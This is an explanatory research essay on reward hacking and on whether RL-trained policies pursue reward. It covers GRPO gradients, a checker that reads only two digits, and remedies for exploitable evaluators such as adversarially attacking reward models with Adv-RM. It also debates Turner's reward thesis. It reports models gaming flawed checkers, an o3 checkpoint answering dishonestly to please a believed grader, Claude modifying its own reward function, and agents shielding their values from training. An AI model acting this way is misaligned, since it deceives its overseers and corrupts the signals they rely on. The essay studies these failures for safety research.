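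These results come from one small model and four puzzles with exact checkers, so they don't show how pathwise training would work with an imperfect reward model. On one puzzle, a simpler method outperformed both estimators. Han and colleagues had the model solve new Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, kept the answers the checker accepted, and fine-tuned the model on them. After five rounds, accuracy reached 99.6% without any reinforcement learning.

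### Does GRPO already carry a slope?

Asadulaev and colleagues propose that GRPO already carries a signal resembling a value function's gradient, even though it has no critic and doesn't differentiate the reward. Their "value-gradient hypothesis" is meant to explain how GRPO can improve the early parts of a long response when the only reward comes at the end. Backpropagation through a differentiable world model carries such a signal back to every step, and Asadulaev and colleagues look for a similar one inside a transformer, the network behind most language models.

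The proof covers a continuous relaxation, in which each token is a continuous quantity with added noise and the reward is differentiable. Under those assumptions, the score-function and backpropagated gradient estimators have the same average. Even under these assumptions, the proof is only loosely connected to GRPO, because it multiplies GRPO's advantage by a separate differentiable reward term that GRPO's actual loss doesn't contain.

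For real transformers, they argue that attention provides a way around the sampled tokens. To process the 50th token, attention draws on the network's internal states at the first 49, so backpropagation from the 50th position also reaches those earlier states. The route through the sampled tokens themselves is missing. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part at each position by

C × √(H / log V)

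where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, V is the size of the vocabulary and C is a constant. With 100,000 tokens, the square root is 0.09 for an entropy of 0.1 and 0.42 for an entropy of 2. The missing part would therefore be small wherever the model is nearly certain of the next token.

The bound is weaker than it looks because it compares GRPO with a softened version of sampling, and C grows without limit as the softening temperature approaches zero, where the softened version becomes actual sampling. The derivation also passes credit between the final-layer states of neighboring positions, but each layer of a standard transformer takes input only from the layer below, so a final-layer state can affect later positions only through the sampled token. Attention carries credit between positions through the lower layers.

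Asadulaev and colleagues tested only part of the idea by training 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, to copy a label from the prompt. The reward was the probability of the correct label, which is differentiable. They predicted each checkpoint's improvement by multiplying the strength of the slope-like signal by the room left for improvement, and the predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. But the answer is a single token, so the task doesn't test whether credit travels back through a long response.

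Even if the hypothesis is right, GRPO's signal gives only the direction for making the tokens the model wrote more or less likely, scaled by the response's advantage. It isn't a reward gradient, because it contains no information about how a reward model's score would change if the text changed slightly. Errors in the reward model's gradient therefore can't reach the policy through it.

### A checker that reads only the last two digits

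Errors in the reward's values can still affect training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, used GRPO to train Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 500 million parameters, on a task with a faulty checker. The model must use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer, but the checker tests only the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a hint that ends with the correct pair but has errors before it, so copying the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

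Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with five random seeds.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Actually correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 56.2% | 97.8% |

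All five runs changed in the same direction, as did runs that started from a different mixture. The checker has no gradient to exploit, and GRPO wouldn't have used one. However, fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy the hint, which made hacking easy. The experiment therefore shows that score-function training can amplify an exploit the model has already learned, but not how readily the model would discover a new one.

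The correct answers declined even though they earned the same reward as the copied hints. To see how this can happen, suppose a policy has separate logits for a correct answer, a copied hint and a rejected answer. The reward's gradient raises the logit of each accepted response in proportion to its current probability, so the more common one grows faster. Copied hints then displace the correct answers if they start as more than half of the accepted answers, as they did in this experiment.

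In a real network, different responses depend on the same weights, so hacks can also grow from a smaller starting fraction. Moya and colleagues prove a general condition for this growth with two terms. The first is never negative and increases with the fraction of hacks, and the second is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. In a smaller simulated problem, correctness improved throughout training when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

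Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. But when they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers against the full solution and used the results to steer the updates away from hacks, 95.2% of the final model's answers were correct.

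## Can the gradient of a learned evaluator be made trustworthy?

Several methods make a learned evaluator's gradient more reliable near its training data, but none guarantees that the gradient is correct farther from that data. Some change how the evaluator learns or the points where training computes its gradient. Others leave the gradient unchanged but limit how far the policy can follow it.

### Fitting the slope

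DDPG's critic learns to predict returns, but the actor uses only the slope of those predictions. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, train the critic on its slope as well. For a policy without noise, they prove that

error in the policy gradient ≤ L/(1 − γ) × E[ ‖∇a Q(s, a) − ∇a Q̂(s, a)‖ ]

Here Q is the true action-value function, Q̂ is the critic, and L limits how fast the policy's action can change with its weights. The bound depends on the critic's error in slope and not on its error in value.

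Nobody knows the true slope, so their method, MAGE, works with the critic's prediction error:

δ = r(s, a) + γ Q̂(s′, π(s′)) − Q̂(s, a)

MAGE trains the critic to shrink both the temporal-difference error δ, as ordinary training does, and the slope of δ with respect to the action, by minimizing ‖∇a δ‖ + λ|δ|. Suppose an extra unit of torque raises the immediate reward by 1 and, through the next state, raises the discounted future return by 3. The critic's slope should then be 4. If it is 2.5, the slope of δ is 1.5, and MAGE corrects the critic even if δ is zero. To calculate the effect through the next state, MAGE learns a model of the dynamics and backpropagates through one predicted step.

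The |δ| term was essential. Without it, the critic for a simulated pendulum quickly became nearly flat everywhere, even though training used the exact dynamics. D'Oro and Jaśkowski couldn't explain why.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski also compared critics' slopes with the true slopes from a differentiable pendulum simulator. MAGE's critic became steadily more accurate, while an ordinary critic failed to predict the slope at all. Both critics trained on actions from one fixed policy, so the ordinary critic had little evidence about what other actions would do. They were still surprised that critics with such poor slopes can train reasonably good policies.

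Over the first 100,000 environment steps, MAGE learned at least as fast as three comparison methods on every task. On the HalfCheetah robot, it reached an average return of about 9,660 within 3 million steps, while TD3 took 10 million to reach 9,637. The same algorithm without slope training reached 8,373, but results varied so much between runs that the difference between the two versions is uncertain. MAGE also depends on its dynamics model, and using a much smaller one lowered its returns.

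### Smoothing the critic

Na and Lee avoid the critic's slope at any single action. Their algorithm, Soft DDPG, averages the critic's target over Gaussian noise w in the next action:

y = r + γ E[ Q(s′, μ(s′) + σw) ]

TD3 also adds noise to this action, but its actor still follows the slope at one point. Soft DDPG's actor instead follows

∇θ μ(s) × E[ Q(s, μ(s) + σw) × w/σ ]

This is a score-function estimate of the smoothed critic's gradient, so the update never differentiates the critic. Averaging over 50 noisy actions requires no new experience because the critic scores them.

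On the earlier one-action task with a narrow rewarded band, Soft DDPG's critic had steadier slopes than DDPG's and showed the rewarded band more clearly.

Na and Lee then replaced the rewards of seven simulated tasks with rewards that change in steps. The Ant robot, for example, earned 50 points the first time it passed each of six distance marks. The table shows average returns on five of the tasks.

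| Task | DDPG, stepped reward | Soft DDPG, stepped reward | DDPG, original reward | Soft DDPG, original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 191 | 272 | 1,704 | 3,742 |
| Hopper | 15 | 22 | 1,244 | 884 |
| Walker2d | 13 | 80 | 2,218 | 1,650 |
| Humanoid | 580 | 144 | 2,496 | 438 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 14,679 | 19,284 | 280 | 9,343 |

Soft DDPG did better on six of the seven tasks with stepped rewards, though some of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. With the original rewards, it did worse on five of the seven. Na and Lee expected some loss there because smoothing biases the critic.

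Na and Lee used a noise level of 0.2 on every task, but they chose it by testing on Ant, so it may not suit the others. With noise of 0.001, learning on Ant collapsed. They attribute this to the lack of smoothing, but the variance of a score-function estimate also grows as the noise shrinks. Soft DDPG changes both the critic's target and the actor's estimator, so the comparison with DDPG doesn't show which change helped.

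### Flattening the reward model

Kim and Sim keep the reward model frozen and change where training takes its gradient. Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), replaces each image's reward with an estimate of the lowest reward nearby:

min r(x + d) over all changes d of length at most ρ

For each update, RSA-FT generates an image and moves it a small distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. It does the same to the generator's weights. It then generates the image again with the altered weights, applies the earlier change to the new image, and uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights.

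A narrow false peak scores badly under this rule because the points right beside it score lower. In the earlier ripple example, the troughs are about 0.13 apart, so a search 0.07 in each direction always reaches one. The lowest nearby score then follows the troughs, which are highest near the true optimum. RSA-FT only approximates this rule because it takes a single step toward the lowest point instead of searching for it.

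Kim and Sim based the method on correlations they had found between a sharper reward and lower scores on PickScore and ImageReward. Both are also reward models, so their scores don't directly measure what people prefer.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with AlignProp on HPSv2 lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a sign of reward hacking. With RSA-FT, PickScore rose to 21.53, and the HPSv2 score also rose, from 24.93 to 32.02. A method that only removed exploits would probably not raise the HPSv2 score this much, so RSA-FT may also have made optimization work better. The benefit was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and RSA-FT brought it to 22.41. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters, but describe it as too small for firm conclusions.

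Gradient penalties and spectral normalization also limit how steep an evaluator can be, but they have to be part of the evaluator's training. RSA-FT can be used with an existing reward model.

### Using disagreement between evaluators

Evaluators trained separately on the same data tend to give similar predictions for that data and different ones elsewhere, so disagreement between them can be a sign that an output is unlike the training data.

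An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, applied this to training on a fixed dataset. They extended SAC from two critics to N and used the lowest prediction in both the critics' targets and the actor's update. If the predictions for an action follow a Gaussian distribution, the lowest is roughly their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. That multiple is about 0.6 for two critics, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500, so adding critics strengthens the penalty on actions whose value is uncertain.

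Some tasks needed as many as 500 critics, and An and colleagues traced this to the critics' action gradients. Suppose an action has two dimensions, and two critics give a recorded action the same value but have slopes of (4, 1) and (4, −1). Moving one unit along the second dimension makes their predictions differ by 2. Moving one unit along the first raises both predictions by 4, so they still match, and the actor receives no penalty even if both are wrong.

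The paper's second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term to the critics' loss that pushes their slopes at recorded actions to point in different directions. If two slopes point in opposite directions, moving either way lowers one of the predictions, so the lowest prediction peaks at the recorded action. On the Hopper tasks that had needed 200 to 500 critics, EDAC needed fewer than 50. The added term makes the actor less likely to leave the data, but it doesn't make any single critic's slope more accurate.

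An and colleagues tested these methods on 18 datasets from three simulated robots, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained online gets 100. Ordinary SAC averaged 16.2, SAC with many critics 84.5, and EDAC 85.2. CQL, which lowers the critic's predictions for unfamiliar actions, averaged 73.7. EDAC's actions also ranged further from the recorded ones than CQL's.

Disagreement between reward models is a weaker sign of poor quality in ordinary outputs than in adversarial ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models for text on the same preferences in different orders, then compared their disagreement with the scores of a third model that stood in for true quality. The correlation was −0.05 for a language model's normal responses and −0.70 for responses designed to fool one of the models. Penalizing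 all disagreement would therefore mostly add noise to training, but penalizing unusually large disagreement could catch exploits.

*GARDO* uses disagreement between reward models to decide which generated images to penalize. It compares an image's rank within its batch on the reward used for training with its average rank on two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% on average on the other two, its uncertainty is the difference, 0.65. GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. It also periodically resets the penalty's reference model to the current generator and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

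The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One set of runs trained on text rendering and the other on GenEval's object tests. HPSv3, a model of human preference, was not used in training or in the uncertainty estimate.

| Training | Text rendering | HPSv3 | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
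| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO kept nearly all of the reward gained by training without a penalty and avoided most of that training's loss in HPSv3. On GenEval, its HPSv3 score still ended below the original model's. These runs used score-function training, so they don't show how well the selective penalty would work with reward gradients.

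### Training on attacks

Another approach is to search for outputs that the evaluator overrates and train it to score them lower. CQL does this for critics by adding a term to the usual loss:

α × ( average Q over actions the critic rates highly − average Q over recorded actions )

Minimizing this term lowers the predictions for actions the actor would move toward and raises those for actions in the data. Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, apply the same idea to predicting the quality of a finished design. The method finds overrated designs by following the model's gradient uphill from designs in the dataset, then trains the model to lower its predictions for those designs.

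Text has no such gradient to follow, so Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to attack reward models by reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacker for responses that the target model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. It exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models:

- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt.
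- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward rewarded gibberish in the middle of long responses.
- Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rewarded responses without punctuation.

Human judges confirmed that the highly scored response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model.

Adv-RM repairs a reward model by pairing about 1,000 of these attacks with ordinary responses, marking the ordinary ones as better, and retraining the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a standard one. In a test with a simulated true reward, peak quality rose only slightly, so the repair mainly made it safer to keep training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another.

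*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar results. Policies trained on its adversarially trained reward models tended to drift less from the original language model, and a language model judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference further.

Mao and colleagues retrained a reward model as a discriminator. This method needs no separate attacker because the generator's own images serve as the attacks.

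### Staying close to the original policy

The simplest remedies leave the evaluator's errors in place and limit how far the policy can move to exploit them. A KL penalty does this by lowering the reward for outputs that the original model rarely produced. Suppose the original model produces an exploit 1,000 times less often than a good output. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the exploit becomes more likely than the good output once its score is about 0.69 higher, because exp(0.69/0.1) is about 1,000. The penalty therefore keeps the policy from exploiting small errors in the reward, but not large ones.

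The KL penalty also blocks improvements that the original model rarely produced. *GARDO* measured this by training generators to draw one to nine objects and then asking for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with a KL penalty of strength 0.04, 27% at 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. GARDO reached 38%. It resets its reference model so that the generator can keep moving, but its penalty therefore doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

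Scaling down the finished adapter, the remedy that worked best for DRaFT, also limits this distance, as does early stopping. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping ends training before the images collapse but does not remove the causes of reward hacking. Early stopping also requires an independent way to tell when quality has begun to fall, since the trained score keeps rising.

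### What the remedies cost

The figures below come from different systems, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Remedy | Extra computation | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | About twice the training time | None found on the tested tasks |
| Soft DDPG | 50 noisy actions per state | Lower returns on 5 of 7 tasks with the original rewards |
| RSA-FT | A second generation and backpropagation per update | None found |
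| SAC with 500 critics | 2.1 times SAC's time, 3.9 times its memory | Poor results on some very small datasets |
| EDAC | 1.4 times SAC's time and memory | None found on most tasks |
| GARDO | Two small extra reward models | Almost none |
| Adv-RM | Three times the GPU hours | None found |
| KL penalty on every image | Running the original model as well | GenEval score of 0.81 instead of 0.94 |

Hundreds of critics are practical for simulated robots because each is a small network and they can all run in parallel. *GARDO* uses existing reward models on the grounds that training an ensemble of value functions for a large image generator would take too much compute. Adv-RM is compute-intensive because each of its two rounds trains an attacking policy and then a new reward model.

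### When the evaluators share an error

A smooth evaluator can still be wrong. For example, the one-joint arm's critic learned a straight line from torques near 1. Noise can't correct this error. Flattening doesn't correct it either, because taking the lowest score within a distance ρ lowers the whole line by 4ρ but leaves its slope at 4.

An ensemble may not help either. If ten critics learn from the same torques and their slopes range from 3.9 to 4.1, their predictions for a torque of 5 differ by at most 0.8, even though all are about 16 too high. MAGE would correct the slope only if its models of the reward and the dynamics were accurate for high torques. A strict limit on distance would keep the torque near 1, which would prevent the overshoot but also keep the arm from finding the best torque, 3.

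Reward models share errors in practice too. Hong and colleagues found that combining several rewards only partly reduced hacking in image generators, because even very different reward models failed to penalize artifacts. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if every reward model scores it highly. Adv-RM searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it is unlikely to find errors that they share. Its attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, but this way of searching makes that result weak evidence that shared errors are rare.

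Correcting an error that all the evaluators share requires information from outside the evaluators. For a critic, that information can come from trying the action and observing the reward. For images, Hong and colleagues took it from a small curated dataset, which they used to train ArtifactReward, a reward model that penalizes artifacts. Adding ArtifactReward to existing reward combinations made the images more realistic and reduced reward hacking.

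## Does training through a critic undercut the claim that reward is not the optimization target?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent trained on reward will not necessarily end up wanting reward. His argument is about training in which reward scales updates based on actions the policy has already taken. An actor trained through a critic learns differently, so it may be an exception.

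### What Turner claimed

In his essay, Turner predicts that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is, because it only changes the network. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The resulting updates make the robot better at recognizing trash, picking it up and throwing it away. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training has shaped its behavior around trash.

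Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This definition is about behavior, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

Turner has narrowed the essay twice. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this as a general description of policy-gradient training and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In September 2023, Turner added that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. DDPG is also model-free, meaning it doesn't learn to predict the environment, and has "policy gradient" in its name. But both of Turner's examples are score-function methods, and the essay's account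 of training fits DDPG poorly and reward backpropagation even worse.

Turner also writes that the choice of algorithm might matter for the first claim, and that some algorithm could exist that does train reward optimizers. He adds that it shouldn't matter for the second claim, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. Training through a critic still works by local updates, so it mainly challenges the first claim.

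### Why a critic might be an exception

Unlike PPO, DDPG and SAC can move the actor toward actions the agent has never tried, because the update follows the critic instead of recorded outcomes. According to *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021), the actor should take the actions that maximize the critic's output. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) likewise describes policy improvement as directly maximizing the Q-function, so the critic's score is an optimization target during this kind of training.

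Training through a critic matters here because Turner's argument relies partly on agents not trying everything. Turner discusses value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of state values and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world gave a huge reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's present state, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner says real agents avoid this because they don't explore every action. A DDPG critic also passes values back from later states, though only approximately, and its actor can move toward unexplored actions.

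Wei Dai and Quintin Pope discussed the same point in the comments on the essay. Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, notices the number and wonders whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent decides against this, training might shift its weights slightly toward trying, because that would raise its expected reward. Pope replied that policy-gradient training has no gradient toward behavior the agent hasn't explored, although a different outer optimizer could look ahead in this way. An actor update through a critic does look ahead to some extent.

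Whether the actor can move toward rewards its own policy hasn't found depends on the critic's data. Suppose the one-joint arm can press a button that adds 10 to its recorded reward, but only by applying a torque of 4. Its policy applies torques around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would press the button about once in a billion tries. If no policy has ever pressed the button, the actor could move toward it only if the critic happened to extrapolate that way. If the replay buffer contains presses by another policy, the critic can learn that a torque of 4 is valuable. The actor then moves to 4 if the critic's predictions rise all the way there, but stops at 3, the best torque for the actual task, if they dip after that.

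In this example, the other policy's data matter more than the action gradient. Q-learning with a few discrete torques could learn to press the button from the same records by comparing predicted values, without differentiating anything.

### Does the estimator decide what the policy learns?

PPO on a reward model falls within Turner's stated scope, while pathwise training on the same reward model arguably falls outside it. Yet apart from PPO's clipping, the two methods have the same average gradient if the policy and its noise are the same and the reward model's score has no jumps. The choice of estimator alone therefore gives little reason to expect a reward optimizer from one and not the other. The trained policies could still differ, because differences in sampling noise can lead two runs to different solutions. The comparison also doesn't cover DDPG, whose noiseless actor has no score-function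 counterpart.

Another dispute in the comments shows why a policy's starting point may matter more. Matthew Gray argued that training will increase any parameter a policy has for how strongly it tries to get reward. Turner replied that simpler habits learned earlier may already produce the rewarded action, leaving no gradient to strengthen reward-directed reasoning.

Both can happen in an invented version of the arm. Suppose its actor mixes a habitual torque h with a torque of 3, which it has correctly predicted will score highest. A weight w sets the mixture:

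a = (1 − w) × h + w × 3

The score is −(a − 3)², as before, and w starts at 0. If h starts at 1, the gradient is 8 for w and 4 for h. With small steps, training ends with w at 1 and h at only about 1.27, so the actor relies entirely on its prediction of what will score highest. If h starts at 2.5, training ends with h at 3 and w at only 0.13, because the habit becomes good enough that increasing w further gains nothing. With a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, both estimators give these gradients on average. The starting value of h at which the result switches depends on the scaling of the two parameters.

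The example assumes that the actor can already predict what will score highest. Pathwise training might help an actor develop that ability sooner, because each sample carries more information. Nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Richard Ngo, commenting on Turner's essay, suggested separating the target of the training algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. The phrase "the agent's optimization target" could mean either. Daniel Filan similarly defended textbook statements that an agent's job is to maximize reward, arguing that they describe what the learning algorithm is for. Training through a critic makes the critic's score the algorithm's target, but what the policy pursues remains an open question.

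A standard actor receives the state but not the critic's output, which is one reason to doubt that it pursues the critic's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Large-scale Robot Exploration* (2024) trains a robot with a discrete-action version of SAC, in which the critic receives the true state of the environment and the actor doesn't. The robot doesn't need the critic after training. Such an actor can't check how the critic would score an action, although it could learn an internal approximation of the critic. Even without that approximation, it could behave like a reward optimizer, which is all Turner's definition requires.

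DDPG also trains the actor to maximize the critic's estimate rather than reward. An actor that follows the arm's straight-line critic to a torque of 5 gets a higher predicted value but less real reward, so it isn't maximizing reward. This argument doesn't apply to reward backpropagation, where the reward model's score is the only reward used in training. A generator that exploits the reward model's errors does receive more of that reward.

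A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* distinguishes the claim that an AI won't maximize something similar to its original reward function from the claim that it won't maximize the number its reward module outputs. An AI could do the latter by, for example, rewriting the module to output the largest possible value. Training through a critic bears more directly on the first claim. It gives no special reason to expect a policy to rewrite its reward module unless the critic has learned to rate such actions highly.

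The policy's architecture and environment can also matter more than the algorithm. In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion, the writer Gwern describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, the network keeps pulling the left one. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch after several failures, without any change to its weights. Turner's note covers REINFORCE, but with the recurrent network REINFORCE produces a policy that tracks reward.

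Gwern concludes that a model-free algorithm can train a policy that optimizes reward, and that a model-based algorithm can train one that doesn't. The same should hold for training through a critic, since a recurrent actor could also learn to switch levers. But the lever example doesn't meet Turner's definition, because the task is to get the reward. We could tell which one the network pursues only if the task and the reward conflicted.

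### Would training favor reward-seeking anyway?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an argument in the comments on Turner's essay that applies to any estimator. Gradient descent tends to find policies that get a lot of reward. The reward never matches the intended task perfectly, so once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. For example, a human rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Each mismatch gives reward-seeking a small advantage, so Christiano expects training to select for it over time, even if the agent never stumbles on a reward button.

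Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as finishing the task. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it didn't produce people who mainly try to maximize it. Christiano thinks this analogy is weak, because human brains seem to do much more than reinforcement learning.

Other commenters tried to identify when each outcome is likely. Steven Byrnes suggested that an agent might come to value the task early in training, while task completion and reward still go together. Once it understands how training works, it could avoid experiences that would change its values. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if mismatches between reward and task are rare, but less so if small mismatches are common. An AI trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate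 highest.

A lower-variance estimator might respond to this small advantage sooner, but it wouldn't change which policy has the advantage. Training through a critic could make a larger difference to Byrnes's scenario, which requires the agent to control what it learns from. PPO updates the policy on its own recent actions, so an agent that avoids an experience gets no direct update from it. DDPG's critic can learn about that experience from older data or another agent's data, and the actor can then move toward the experience. This is probably the most important way that training through a critic weakens Turner's case. However, the effect depends on replaying other policies' experience, so it applies less to REPPO, which uses pathwise updates but discards its data after each round.

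If Christiano is right, Turner's prediction can also fail for PPO and REINFORCE, so refuting it doesn't require an algorithm outside the note's scope.

### Consulting an evaluator when acting

In later essays, Turner distinguishes training an agent with an evaluator from building an agent that aims for high evaluations. In one example, a mother who wants her child to work hard could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. As the second child gets smarter, it has more incentive to find behavior that she rates highly but involves no work. Turner expects an AI designed like the second child to search for inputs that fool its evaluator, but says this warning is not about using an evaluator to give rewards during training.

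Training an actor through a critic involves a similar search, but the optimizer does it by changing the actor's weights, and the search ends when training ends. If someone then replaced the arm's faulty critic with an accurate one, the actor would still apply a torque of 5. A system that uses the evaluator to choose its outputs would respond to the replacement immediately.

| How the system chooses an output | Is the evaluator used at that moment? | Effect of replacing the evaluator after training |
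|---|---|---|
| A DDPG or SAC actor acts alone | No | None |
| A generator trained by reward backpropagation makes an image | No | None |
| A critic picks the best of several proposed actions | Yes | The choice can change |
| The critic's gradient adjusts each action | Yes | The adjustment can change |
| A tree search uses a value network to compare moves | Yes | The search can favor other moves |

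The same actor can appear in more than one row. For example, Park and colleagues improved policies at test time by moving each action one step up the critic's gradient.

A system can consult an evaluator without having a high evaluation as its goal. Turner gives the example of someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best. That person may care about how the plan turns out, rather than about finding the plan that would feel best. The risk of selecting for the evaluation itself grows with the amount of search. For example, Lin and colleagues' critic did worse with thirty-two proposed actions than with four. Turner has suggested that the key factor may be how much of a system's computation comes from search at run time.

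Search can also correct an evaluator's estimates if the search reaches real outcomes. One answer in *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as optimizing a combination of predicted and actual reward. AlphaGo's search combines a value network's estimates with the results of simulated games played to the end. When a critic scores a robot's proposed actions, its scores can't be checked against real outcomes in this way until the robot acts.

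### What existing tests show

To find out what a policy pursues, researchers need to test it in situations where goals that coincided during training call for different behavior. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with agents trained with PPO in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a video game, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. It had learned to pursue something that coincided with reward in training, even when this meant missing the reward.

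That result fits Turner's prediction, but the agents had no way to learn about a reward signal separate from the game. The result also depended heavily on training conditions, since placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Changing the training objective can help too. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents were more robust when training focused on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible result, instead of maximizing their average reward over random levels.

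Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and critic in CoinRun learned different proxies for the coin. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a particular location. PPO's critic affects the actor only through estimates of how well actions turned out. An actor that followed its critic's gradient might pick up the critic's mistaken goal more directly, but this experiment didn't test that.

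Recent evidence from language models, which doesn't involve reward gradients, also challenges Turner's prediction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second, so it is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the developer.

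They applied this test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one example, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and shown data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

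The answer of 4 seems to fit Turner's definition, in which a model chooses reward without completing the task. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect another goal, so their results don't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Developers normally train language models with score-function methods, which suggests that reward-seeking can grow without a reward gradient.

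Turner's 2025 essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, defends the original prediction but revises part of the argument. Turner had assumed that agents would learn about reward only after developing other goals. Language models already understand reward from pre-training, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

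### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained policies on one frozen evaluator with both estimators and then tested what they pursue in unfamiliar situations. The blogger Max H comes close to suggesting such a test in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, which guesses that a Dreamer agent trained to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximizer than Langosco and colleagues' agents did, because Dreamer's developers worked harder on building an effective maximizer. Turner expressed interest in a bet, but doubted that this kind of pressure from researchers was strong enough to produce policies that care about reward. Testing the prediction might not isolate the effect of the estimator, since DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use score-function updates for discrete actions such as moves in a maze.

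A cleaner test could use a continuous version of CoinRun in which the agent steers toward an object. Researchers would freeze an evaluator that scores each action, then train two copies of the same noisy policy on it, one with each estimator, until both reached the same score. They would then move the coin and see whether each policy goes to the coin, to the end of the level or to wherever the evaluator gives the highest score. That last place must differ from the other two, or the test can't distinguish the evaluator's influence from an ordinary habit.

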